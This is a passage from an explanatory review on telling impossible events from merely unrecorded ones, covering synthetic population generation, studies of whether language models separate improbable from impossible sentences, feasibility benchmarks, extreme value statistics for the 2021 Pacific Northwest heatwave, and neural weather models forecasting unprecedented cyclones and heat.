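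However, somebody has to write the list, and Garrido, Borysov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* that this may not be practical when there are dozens of attributes. They also warn that an "impossible" combination is sometimes only a very unlikely one that the modeller has decided to exclude, such as a child under 15 with an income. Abbasi and colleagues give a young person in full retirement as an example of a logically impossible combination, but an army might retire a 22-year-old soldier after a serious injury. If a planner put that rule on the list, it would exclude the soldier however much data the model had.

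### When "impossible" means "not in the records"

The feasibility scores have a similar problem. Kim and Bansal, Lim and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues all count a generated person as impossible if that person's combination of attributes is missing from the million Korean records. But those records are also a sample, so some of the missing combinations must be sampling zeros.

An earlier experiment by Garrido and colleagues mislabeled many possible combinations as impossible. They trained models on part of a Danish travel survey and counted a generated combination as a structural zero if it was absent from both the training data and a test set of 14,054 people. In their simplest test, a combination consisted only of the municipalities where a trip began and ended. Their best model produced about 20 supposed structural zeros for every sampling zero. But people can travel between any two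 municipalities in Denmark, so nearly all of those trips were possible.

The Korean records are much more complete, but the published figures show that they still miss many real combinations. Suppose we add the remaining records to the 5% sample one at a time, in random order. At first, about 46% of the added records contain a new combination, but the average over all of them is 23%. The rate keeps falling, so it must end below 23%. It falls fastest at the start, in proportional terms, because more common combinations tend to turn up first. Given the starting rate and the average, the final rate therefore cannot be much below 9%.

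If researchers surveyed another million people from the same population, roughly 9–23% of them would have combinations that are missing from the existing records. The feasibility score would count all these real people as impossible. A perfect generator, one that produced people in their true proportions, would therefore have a feasibility of only about 77–91%. Its diversity would be in the same range, because the comparison would be between two equally large samples of the same population.

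The language model's feasibility of 95.3% is higher than we would expect from a perfect generator, because the model generated common combinations too often. It produced only 120,541 different combinations, fewer than half as many as the real records contain. The diffusion model's two scores are both within the range for a perfect generator, although this doesn't prove that all its people are possible. The standard VAE's 71.8% is below the range, so it seems to generate too many strange people, some of whom may be impossible.

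Kim and Bansal's evidence for their assumption about distance has the same weakness. They showed that generated combinations found in the million records tend to lie closer to the sample than those not found there. But possible combinations far from the sample are likely to be rare, and rare combinations are more likely to be missing from the records. The result would therefore look much the same if many of the distant combinations were rare rather than impossible.

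The Montreal scores are more reliable because seven attributes allow far fewer combinations. After the first 1% of that survey, only about 2% of the remaining records contained a new combination, so a perfect generator would score at least 98% on feasibility. The GANs scored 90–94%, so they did make mistakes, though these may include producing rare people too often as well as producing impossible ones.

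Some artificial people can be identified as impossible regardless of the survey's coverage, because their attributes contradict each other. The Montreal data records whether each person travelled that day, so a person must have at least one trip if marked as travelling and none otherwise. Abbasi and colleagues checked their artificial people against this rule, and their most consistent combination of models broke it for 321 people out of 162,588.

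## Do language models separate the impossible from the merely unlikely?

Lim and colleagues hoped that GPT-2 had learned from ordinary text what kinds of people can exist, but their population scores could not show whether it had. Other researchers have tested language models more directly, with sentences about ordinary, strange and impossible events.

### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) sort event descriptions into four modal categories: probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable. For example, using ice to chill a drink is probable, using snow is improbable, using fire seems impossible, and using yesterday is inconceivable. An impossible event breaks a law of nature, but people can still imagine it, as they do when they read about magic. Nobody can imagine an inconceivable event in any world, at least if they take the words literally,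 because yesterday isn't the kind of thing that could cool a drink.

If a large set of records contained no drinks chilled with snow, their absence would be a sampling zero, because such drinks are possible. Drinks chilled with fire (impossible) or with yesterday (inconceivable) would both be structural zeros. A system that has to deal with unseen cases therefore depends mainly on telling improbable cases from impossible ones, and much less on telling impossible cases from inconceivable ones.

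Hu and colleagues wrote 70 items of this kind, each with one ending per category, and asked 149 people to sort them. Another 50 people rated the likelihood of the events from 0 to 100.

| Category | Example ending | Answers that matched the researchers' label | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
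| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. For improbable events, 36% of the answers were "probable" and 7% were "impossible". For impossible events, 12% were "improbable". Likelihood ratings did not differ reliably between impossible and inconceivable events, so people seem to use something other than likelihood to distinguish them.

The labels record common sense, which can be wrong. For example, people can chill drinks using fire, because many caravans have a fridge that runs on a gas flame. The flame boils ammonia out of water, and the ammonia condenses and then draws heat from the fridge as it evaporates. A model that classed chilling a drink with fire as impossible would be wrong, even though it would match the researchers' label and probably most people's first reaction.

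In earlier studies that Hu and colleagues summarise, even preschool children could tell ordinary events from impossible ones, but they tended to say that improbable events, such as growing a beard down to one's toes, were impossible too. Children get better at telling improbable events from impossible ones as they grow older. One explanation is that a young child tries to imagine the event, fails, and concludes that it cannot happen.

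### What a sentence's probability measures

Hu and colleagues then gave the same items to five language models, ranging from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a Llama 3 with 70 billion. For each ending they calculated the surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the ending's probability given the words before it. If a model gave "snow" a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "fire" 1 in 4,000, the surprisal of "fire" would be two bits higher. They averaged surprisal over the tokens in each ending so that long endings would not score higher just because of their length.

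In all five models, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. Ungrammatical endings, such as "chilling a drink using onto", were included as a check and had the highest surprisal. A simpler program that based its probabilities on counts of word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the four categories, so the language models had learned more than which phrases people write.

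But a difference in averages does not give a cut-off between possible and impossible events. People rated nearly all the impossible and inconceivable events close to zero, while the models' surprisal for these events varied widely. Fiction also makes a cut-off harder to set, because it describes impossible things such as dragons and talking animals.

A low probability can also have causes unrelated to what is possible. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of odd sentence in eight models. Sentences with an odd meaning had consistently higher surprisal, and so lower probability, than ungrammatical ones. Someone who sees only the probability cannot tell whether a sentence is ungrammatical, strange, or about something impossible.

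### When the impossible word fits the topic

"The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" describes an odd but possible event, since an explorer might take a job as a traffic warden. "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" describes an impossible one, even though "brake" fits the topic of cars much better than "explorer" does.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, used such pairs to separate the effects of possibility and topic. They had 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin, and counted a model as correct if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. They report testing 35 base models, though their English results list 40. The table shows the range of scores across those 40 models, with example endings for "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ..."

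| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical) | stamp (off topic) | 95–100% |
| doctor (typical) | medication (on topic) | 86–98% |
| patient (unusual, on topic) | stamp (off topic) | 87–99% |
| patient (unusual, on topic) | medication (on topic) | 69–79% |
| guest (unusual, off topic) | stamp (off topic) | 68–85% |
| guest (unusual, off topic) | medication (on topic) | 17–43% |

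In the last row, every model did worse than guessing, although the first row alone would suggest that these models almost always identify what is possible. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters, scored lowest, preferring the impossible sentence in about five pairs out of six. Random guessing cannot explain a score that low. The models' choices followed the topic, which pointed to the wrong answer.

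The hardest Mandarin pairs gave similar results, with scores from 22% to 50%. One pair compares a student who hangs up a maths problem, perhaps on a wall, with a student who baffles the maths problem. Only the first is possible, but "baffles" often comes up when people talk about maths.

Larger models did not do better on the hardest pairs. Michaelov and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. On pairs like "doctor" and "medication", the smallest model scored 61% and the largest 92%. On the hardest pairs, like "guest" and "medication", they scored 30% and 29%, down from 45% and 46% before training, when their probabilities were close to random. Training improved both models on all the other comparisons.

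This makes sense because these models had learned only to predict text, and a sentence about a disease is much more likely to contain "medication" than "guest". The models also did better when the word that made the event possible was common and the word that made it impossible was rare. The results confirm that the probability of a sentence is not a judgement about whether the event is possible. They don't show that the models lack the knowledge to make that judgement, because nobody asked the models whether a medication can discover a cure.

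The pairs also cover only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something that only a living thing can do. A model might do better or worse on other kinds, such as baking a cake in a freezer.

### Looking inside the model

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) responded to such results by looking for the missing knowledge in the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that a model calculates for each token as it processes a sentence. The paper tested whether the activations for possible and impossible sentences differ consistently, even when the sentences' probabilities are misleading.

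To find out, they took pairs of sentences from the 70 items, such as the improbable "Someone chilled a drink using snow" and the impossible "Someone chilled a drink using fire". They ran each sentence through the model separately and recorded the activations at the final full stop, when the model has processed everything before it. For each pair, they subtracted the impossible sentence's activations from the improbable one's, then averaged these differences over all the pairs to get a difference vector. Averaging cancels out much of what is specific to one pair, such as the difference between snow and fire, and keeps what the pairs have in common.

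Here is a small version with invented numbers, in which each sentence has only two activations instead of thousands:

| Pair | Improbable | Impossible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilling a drink using snow / fire | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Baking a cake inside an air fryer / a freezer | (5, 2) | (1, 3) | (4, −1) |
| Average difference | | | (3, −1) |

To classify a new pair, the researchers multiply each sentence's activations by the matching numbers in the vector and add the results. If the activations for "washing your hair with detergent" are (2, 5), its score is 3 × 2 − 1 × 5 = 1. If those for "washing your hair with a rainbow" are (1, 6), its score is 3 × 1 − 1 × 6 = −3. Detergent has the higher score, so the method correctly labels detergent improbable and the rainbow impossible.

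A model recalculates its activations in each layer, so Lepori and colleagues used the layer that worked best on pairs held back from the 70 items. They built a separate vector for each pair of categories and tested the vectors on sentences from other studies. In those tests, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories in the five models with at least two billion parameters. Brown University's news release about the study, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, reports that the vectors were roughly 85% accurate on even the most similar categories, such as improbable and impossible. The vectors worked less well in the smaller models, where sentence probability sometimes did better.

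The tests included sentences from the set Michaelov and colleagues used for their hard English pairs. In one pair, the first sentence says a traveller funded scientific research and the second says a microscope did. The impossible sentence had the higher probability in such pairs, but the vectors reliably identified the possible one. A model can therefore be more likely to write an impossible sentence than a possible one even when its activations distinguish the two.

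However, the two studies label these sentences differently. Michaelov and colleagues call a microscope that funds research impossible, while Lepori and colleagues call it inconceivable, because a microscope is the wrong kind of thing to fund anything. On the hard pairs, then, Lepori and colleagues succeeded in separating the improbable from the inconceivable, which is easier than separating the improbable from the impossible. Only one of their three sets of sentences from other studies contained events labelled impossible, such as a person about to be born with two wings, so the evidence that the improbable–impossible vector works on new material comes only from that set.

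A simpler method, which used the directions along which activations vary most in ordinary Wikipedia text, also did well on the hard pairs, so separating those pairs may not require anything specific to possibility. The difference vectors also handled sentences with the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", but the simpler method did less well on these.

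As OLMo 2 7B was trained, its activations first came to separate inconceivable events from all others, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The distinctions emerged in the same order from small models to large ones, and from a model's early layers to its later ones. Hu and colleagues had seen the last distinction emerge late in the sentence probabilities of an earlier OLMo model. They noted the resemblance to children's development but warned against treating a model's training as a copy of it.

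### Agreeing with people and agreeing with the facts

Lepori and colleagues also used the vectors to predict how people would sort each event. They fitted a formula that turns a sentence's scores on the vectors into the share of people who would call the event possible. These are some of the examples they give for Gemma 2 9B:

| Someone is about to ... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
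|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

Sentence probability barely distinguishes the four events, while the vectors match people's answers fairly well, including their uncertainty about staying awake for five days. But that is possible, since Randy Gardner, a 17-year-old in California, stayed awake for 11 days in the winter of 1963–64. Nearly half of the people in the survey were therefore wrong, and a model that matched their answers perfectly would be just as unsure whether it is possible.

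The gas fridge raises the same problem. All these tests score models against common sense, so they reward a model for sharing people's mistakes. People make few mistakes about most everyday events, but they probably make more about unfamiliar ones, where a system most needs to know whether something is possible.

### Do the vectors affect what a model writes?

A model's activations might differ between possible and impossible sentences without the difference affecting its output. To check, Lepori and colleagues added a vector to the activations of two models while the models continued 30 sentence openings. They call the results preliminary.

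For the opening "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma 2 2B normally produced endings such as "spoon" and "bottle of milk". When the researchers pushed its activations towards the impossible, it produced "new song" and "video game". When they pushed them towards the inconceivable, it produced "smile". On average, the unaltered model assigned lower probabilities to the endings as the researchers moved from improbable to impossible to inconceivable, as we would expect if the vectors used to push the activations represent these categories.

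Other examples are less convincing. Llama 3.2 3B continued "Someone hit the ball with a" with "hammer", "bat" and "club" when pushed towards the inconceivable, though people can hit a ball with any of these. Some endings were fragments that fit no category. The researchers compared the altered models only with unaltered ones, so it is unclear how much of the strangeness a random push would have caused. The experiment is some evidence that the vectors affect what a model writes, but the researchers tested only those that separate probable events from the other three categories, not the one that separates improbable events from impossible ones.

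Overall, Lepori and colleagues describe what these models contain more accurately, but Michaelov and colleagues are right that sentence probability does not reliably reveal it.

Both studies also use an easier task than most real systems face. The method only has to choose between two sentences, as in Dai and colleagues' grammar tests, whereas a program that checks hospital records or bookings receives one strange case at a time. The program needs a cut-off that works for all kinds of event, and 85% accuracy on pairs does not show that such a cut-off exists.

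The models in these studies are also small or old. The largest model Michaelov and colleagues list has 14 billion parameters, and the largest Lepori and colleagues used has 13 billion. Brown University compares the two-billion-parameter threshold with current models of more than a trillion. The results could be a poor guide to how well the best models of 2026 separate the impossible from the unlikely.

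### Rules and habits

Aeroplanes generally have wings and carry passengers. People think an aeroplane has wings because it is an aeroplane, but that carrying passengers is just something most aeroplanes happen to do. This difference matters for unseen cases, because an exception is usually possible even if nobody has recorded one, but may not be if the property comes from being that kind of thing.

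Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested whether language models can tell these two kinds of property apart. The paper went online in July 2026 but comes from a 2024 conference, so the newest model in it is GPT-4. They first asked 84 people to rate 208 statements from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, falling only to 2.6 when "Because they are airplanes" was added at the start. The same addition lowered the score for the statement about passengers from 1.8 to 0.6.

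A model could appear to understand this distinction just by tracking how common each property is, since nearly all aeroplanes have wings and many fly without passengers. The researchers therefore tested whether the models' judgements still separated the two kinds of property after they controlled for how common each one was. The difference largely disappeared in six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, but was barely detectable in GPT-3.5 and clear in GPT-4. When the researchers compared each item's two properties, the correlation between the models' judgements and people's was between 0.21 and 0.28 for the BERT-type models, 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for GPT-4.

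Some of this improvement may come from a change of method. For the six older models, the researchers measured the similarity between the internal representations of "airplanes" and "have wings". They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the questions in words, as they had with people. The older models might have looked better if they had been able to answer questions, but the change of method can't explain the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

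Newer models also separate the two kinds of property. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, asked twelve models how characteristic various properties are. Two were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. All twelve rated properties such as laying eggs (for ducks) as more characteristic than merely common ones such as having a radio (for cars). The ratings also rose with each model's estimate of how common the property was, so frequency may account for part of the difference.

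Even a perfect score on such a test would not show that a model knows what is impossible. The model might be treating every characteristic property as a strict rule, in which case it would wrongly deny that an aeroplane that loses its wings in a crash is still an aeroplane, or that a duck that never lays an egg is still a duck.

### Asking recent models directly

When asked directly about strange events, recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) used sets of four sentences. In one set, a goalkeeper, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina catches a football by hand on a football pitch. Eight students sorted 120 sentences into four grades, from clearly plausible to clearly implausible. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the students agreed with one another at 0.529, and GPT-5.1,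 set to reason at length, agreed with them at 0.530.

The models did worst on only somewhat implausible sentences, like the one about the hockey player. The best model placed just 57% of these correctly, and the students also disagreed most about them. But a hockey player and a ballerina can both catch a football, so the study tests how well models grade unlikely events and leaves out impossible ones.

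*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on impossible tasks. The title comes from a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Some models recommended walking because the distance was short, even though the car has to be there. The main test has 1,145 requests for plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. Most include distances, prices or other numbers that invite a calculation. A model passes if it points out the problem and does not make a plan.

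Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the twelve models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight of the models scored below 30%. These scores are a poor measure of how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the final test included only requests that had caused a failure. If a request was too easy, a program rewrote it until a strong model got it wrong.

In many of the failures, the model identified the problem but made the plan anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of all its answers. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked each model about the physical facts alone. Each answered correctly more than 90% of the time, so in most of these cases the model had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it.

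That follow-up covered only cases in which the model had noticed the problem. Claude Opus 4.6, probably one of the four, noticed it and complied in 13% of its answers, but in another 41% it made the plan without raising the problem. It may have had the relevant knowledge in those cases too, but the follow-up did not test for it.

When Wu and colleagues instructed two models to check first whether a task was feasible, both scored considerably higher. It is hard to know whether the models got better at telling the impossible from the unlikely, because every request in the test is impossible. A model that objected to anything strange would get a perfect score. Such a model might also object to unusual requests that make sense, and models do sometimes treat real news as false. A fairer test would mix the impossible requests with strange ones that work, such as chilling a drink with a gas flame.

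A better test would also need cases that ordinary experience does not settle. The existing tests are mostly about familiar things such as drinks, cars and spoons, and there is plenty of text about what people do with them. Medicine has many cases that are harder to judge. For example, surgeons sometimes leave a patient's own heart in place and connect a donor's heart beside it. A heart recording from such a patient can accurately show two separate heartbeats, even though it looks like an equipment fault or a mix-up between two patients.

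## Can a record of past extremes show that a stronger one is impossible?

Suppose the highest temperature in a town's 70-year record is 36 °C. A day of 40 °C might be impossible there, or it might just happen less than once in 70 years. Unlike a patient with two hearts, 40 °C lies on the same scale as the recorded cases, so statisticians can look at how quickly temperatures become rarer as they rise and estimate the highest one possible. They use extreme value theory, which engineers also use to decide how high to build dykes and researchers have applied to failures of AI models.

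### Where the curve stops

The usual method keeps only the highest temperature of each year. If each of these is the largest of many similar, independent values, theory says that the yearly maxima should roughly follow a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. This is a family of curves with three parameters. The location μ sets where a typical maximum lies, the scale σ sets how much the maxima vary, and the shape ξ (xi) sets how the curve ends. The chance that a year's maximum is no higher than y is

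exp(−[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]<sup>−1/ξ</sup>)

If ξ is zero or positive, the curve has no upper limit. (At zero, the formula takes a limiting form.) If ξ is negative, the expression in square brackets falls to zero when y reaches μ − σ/ξ, the upper endpoint. The chance that the maximum is no higher than this endpoint is 1, so under this curve every higher temperature is a structural zero, with a probability of exactly zero.

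Here are two invented curves with μ = 32 °C and σ = 1.5 °C:

| A year's maximum is higher than this | ξ = −0.3 | ξ = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 2 years | 32.5 °C | 32.5 °C |
| Once in 10 years | 34.5 °C | 34.9 °C |
| Once in 70 years | 35.6 °C | 36.7 °C |
| Once in 1,000 years | 36.4 °C | 38.5 °C |
| Never (upper endpoint) | 37 °C | 42 °C |

The curves are almost the same in ordinary years, but their endpoints are five degrees apart. About 70 years of data are barely enough to distinguish them, because they differ much only in the few hottest years. Even if the second curve is right, there is a 50% chance that 70 years will pass without a day above 37 °C.

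A statistician who reports only the best-fitting curve can therefore mistake a rare temperature for an impossible one. A day above 38 °C is impossible under the first curve but occurs about once in 450 years under the second. Someone who thinks the two curves are equally likely should expect such a day about once in 900 years.

### The heatwave of June 2021

At the end of June 2021, extreme heat hit the Pacific Northwest, the region around Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. Portland's airport reached 46.7 °C, five degrees above its previous record. The village of Lytton in British Columbia set a Canadian record of 49.6 °C, and a wildfire destroyed it the next day. Only about half of the region's households had air conditioning. *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of 619 extra deaths in British Columbia,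 196 in Washington and 100 in Oregon.

To study how unusual the heat was, they averaged each day's highest temperature over the region and took the hottest day of each year. The highest value from 1950 to 2020 was 34.0 °C. They fitted a GEV distribution to those years and let its location parameter rise with global temperature, because the region's summers had been warming. The distribution fit the data very well. Its upper endpoint for the 2021 climate was 35.5 ± 1.3 °C. The regional average reached 39.7 °C on the hottest day of the heatwave.

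The curve had therefore given zero probability to something that then happened. Philip and colleagues tried two other ways of fitting it:

| How they fitted the curve | Shape ξ | How often heat like that of 2021 should occur |
|---|---|---|
| Data to 2020 | About −0.4 | Never |
| Data to 2020, but only curves that allow 39.7 °C | About −0.2 | At most once in 10,000 years |
| Data including 2021 | Between −0.5 and 0 | About once in 1,000 years |

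They found none of the three fully satisfactory. The second matched the earlier years noticeably worse than the first. They based their published estimate on the third, but could say with 95% confidence only that such heat occurs less often than once in 100 years.

One possible explanation is bad luck. Philip and colleagues point out that the heatwave covered about 1.5% of the world's land, so it could have struck any of some 60 regions of that size. A once-in-1,000-years heatwave should then hit one of them about every 15 years, and researchers will naturally study the region it hits. The other possibility is that some process amplified the heat in a way not seen in earlier heatwaves. The earlier years would then be a poor guide to how hot the region can get, even with a carefully fitted curve.

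Including the heatwave in the data does not test the curve, because a fitted endpoint always lies above the highest value used to fit it. If the region had reached 45 °C, the third curve's endpoint would have been above 45 °C. That curve also could not have warned anyone, because it was fitted after the heatwave.

Bercos-Hickey, O'Brien and Wehner (2022), in *Anthropogenic Contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, object that the new curves also fit badly. At individual weather stations, the data up to 2020 generally agreed with a GEV distribution, but when they added 2021, a standard test rejected the curve at many stations. Some of these rejections are to be expected when researchers choose a region because of its extreme heat, but they still suggest that a single curve cannot describe both the ordinary summers and the heatwave.

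The disagreement affects a well-known claim by Philip and colleagues that the heatwave would have been "virtually impossible" without human-caused warming. Bercos-Hickey and colleagues reply that a curve that fails to describe the event cannot support this claim. On their reading, the statistics show only that such heat was virtually impossible under any weather conditions seen before, with or without warming. They instead ran two regional weather models with and without the effects of human-caused warming, and found that it had made the heatwave about 0.8–1 °C hotter. This method does not require estimating how likely the heatwave was.

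### Using data from other stations

A station has only one maximum per year, so 70 years of records leave ξ very uncertain. Data from neighbouring stations, which have similar climates, can help narrow the estimate. *Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023) tested this at 438 stations in the American part of the region, using only pre-2021 data.

In a model fitted to each station separately, allowing only for greenhouse gases, the 2021 heatwave exceeded the estimated endpoint at 38.1% of the stations. Adding drought, urban growth and the El Niño cycle in the Pacific reduced the share to 28.1%, and also requiring nearby stations to have similar curves reduced it to 10.3%. One heatwave raises temperatures at many stations at once, so their readings are not independent. Allowing for this reduced the share to 3.4%. Even at those stations, the 2021 temperature was within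 the margin of error of the endpoint.

Pooling the stations is an improvement, but part of its success comes from higher endpoints. At many coastal stations, the estimate of ξ was negative but close to zero, which makes the endpoint finite but very high. A limit of 60 °C would rarely be exceeded, but it would be little help to a hospital planner. Zhang and colleagues also knew what had happened in 2021 when they designed the model. In an earlier version that left out urban growth, temperatures exceeded the endpoint at 9.4% of the stations. It would be fairer to settle the method before the next heatwave and then test it on that heatwave.

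The limits also change with greenhouse gas levels. When Zhang and colleagues set greenhouse gases in the model back to their 1950 level, the share of stations that exceeded their endpoints rose from 3.4% to 14.2%. Some temperatures beyond the model's limits in 1950 were within them by 2021, so a limit that is correct at one time can later be too low.

*Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves* (Risser, 2024) applied similar methods to 7,992 stations around the world. Risser fitted the curves without 1,545 yearly maxima that were far above the usual maxima at their stations, then used those maxima as the test. The pooled method accounted for 69.5% more of the supposedly impossible temperatures than fitting each station alone. Many of the earlier zeros therefore came from the method, not the climate.

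Before running this test, Risser had to separate real extremes from faulty readings. A reading counted as real only if a nearby station, or the same station at a nearby time, also had unusual heat. Of 1,692 candidates, 1,545 passed and 147 failed. A program that deleted every reading above a fitted endpoint would therefore remove some faulty readings, but also many of the most important days in the record.

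### Limits from physics and simulated years

Physics can set a limit without using the highest temperature on record. As the ground heats the air above it, the air becomes more likely to rise. If it rises far enough, it forms storm clouds that shade and cool the ground. How hot the surface can get before this happens depends mainly on the temperature several kilometres up and on how moist the air is near the ground. The surface can get hotter when the air aloft is warm and the air near the ground is dry. Risser notes that limits from atmospheric theory generally describe idealised conditions that may rarely occur. They can rule out a temperature under given conditions, but a planner would still need to know how often those conditions occur.

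Climate models can help by simulating far more years than anyone has observed. McKinnon and Simpson (2022), in *How Unexpected Was the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave?*, used 50 simulations of the years 1850–2020, or 8,550 years in all. They looked at places in the model where temperatures vary much as they do at stations in the Pacific Northwest. For all but one station, some of these places had a day as far above normal as the hottest day of the 2021 heatwave.

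They also used the simulations to test the GEV method, since they knew what was possible in the simulated world. For each of 351 places with an exceptionally hot event, they fitted a curve to 71 years without the event, about as many years as Philip and colleagues had. In 64% of the places, the curve gave the event a probability of zero, although it had happened in the simulation. The curve had passed a standard test in 350 of the 351 places. A curve can therefore fit 71 years well and still have an endpoint that is much too low.

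McKinnon and Simpson chose places where something extreme had happened and tested the curves on the largest event in thousands of simulated years, so the 64% doesn't mean that most fitted curves are this badly wrong everywhere. But people most need a correct limit for these extreme events.

Simulation left it uncertain how rare the heatwave was. McKinnon and Simpson estimated that the heat at the most extreme stations would occur about once in 100,000 years, making it a hundred times rarer than Philip and colleagues estimated. Some of the gap may come from comparing single stations with a regional average. Still, most people would plan very differently for events at these two frequencies, even though they would call both "possible".

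### Taking away the strongest cyclones

Neural weather models learn from decades of past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines observations with a physical model. They don't have a fitted endpoint, but they might still fail to predict anything stronger than they have seen. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) by removing strong storms from the training data. A "gray swan" is a sampling zero, an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

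Sun and colleagues trained versions of FourCastNet, an early neural weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. For one version, they removed every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This took out a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on a five-point scale. For another, they removed a random quarter but kept the strong cyclones, to check whether having less data mattered. For two more, they removed the strong cyclones of just one ocean basin. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, then tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

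| Strong cyclones missing from training | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| None (random quarter of the data removed) | About the same |
| All those in the tropics | Strengthening nearly stopped at about 980 hPa |
| Those in the western Pacific | Pacific storms strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Those in the North Atlantic | Atlantic storms strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |

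The version trained without strong tropical cyclones still forecast weak cyclones, everyday weather and the paths of storms as well as the others. But when a forecast began with a cyclone stronger than any in training, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. None of its forecasts matched the lowest pressures the storms reached. Pressure did fall to 970 hPa in a few forecasts, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. The output looked like an ordinary forecast of a weaker storm, so a forecaster would have had no warning of the error.

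This version's training data included pressures below 988 hPa from many deep storms outside the tropics, but those storms did not help. They get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from water vapour that condenses in rising air, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Strong tropical cyclones from another basin helped, though less than local ones. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong cyclones from that basin did about as well as the one trained on all the data.

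Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts reproduced a balance of forces found in real cyclones. Away from the surface, the force that pulls air towards the storm's centre nearly balances the outward effects of the storm's spin and the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts lacked this balance, both in the version trained without strong tropical cyclones and in the one trained on everything. The second version still forecast strong storms fairly well, so it must have relied at least partly on examples of such storms and not on this balance.

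### New to one place or new everywhere

Help from other basins may explain why neural models sometimes forecast record weather successfully. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, describes a 2026 study by Sun and others of the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024. The rainfall was about twice the region's maximum in the training data. Two neural models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead.

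The study calls this "translocation", which means applying what a model has learned in one place to another. Extrapolation would mean forecasting something stronger than the model had seen anywhere. The forecast does not contradict the cyclone experiment, because rain that is unheard of in Dubai can resemble rain that is common elsewhere. A global model can correctly forecast a local sampling zero and still be unable to forecast a storm that would be unprecedented worldwide.

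Studies of record-breaking weather disagree about how well neural models do, partly because they test the models on different tasks. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) cites a global comparison, led by Zhongwei Zhang, in which three neural models predicted too few records and underestimated their size. The more a record exceeded the previous one, the larger the error. A physics-based forecast from the European weather centre, ECMWF, did better.

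Van Velthoven and colleagues, like Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that this comparison was unfair. Suppose a city's record is 40 °C, and in five days it is equally likely to reach 36 °C or 42 °C. A model trained to minimise its squared error will forecast the average, 39 °C. If the city reaches 42 °C, the forecast will miss the record, even though the model may have judged the odds perfectly. A single physics-based run does not average in this way and might show 42 °C. Researchers can compare the two fairly by using ensembles, sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes.

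On that comparison, the newer neural models did well. In Wessel and colleagues' study of heat over land in 2022, 39–45% of the new records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for two neural ensembles. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, but its forecasts of extreme heat still scored worse overall.

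The evidence is weaker for records broken by a wide margin. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four neural ensembles on the same year. Their two-day forecasts of record heat scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble's. For heat far beyond the old record, the advantage grew to 55–62%. But only 28 readings were that hot, and the advantage came mostly from fewer false alarms. On those 28 readings, three of the four did worse than the physics-based ensemble. Results for record winds were mixed.

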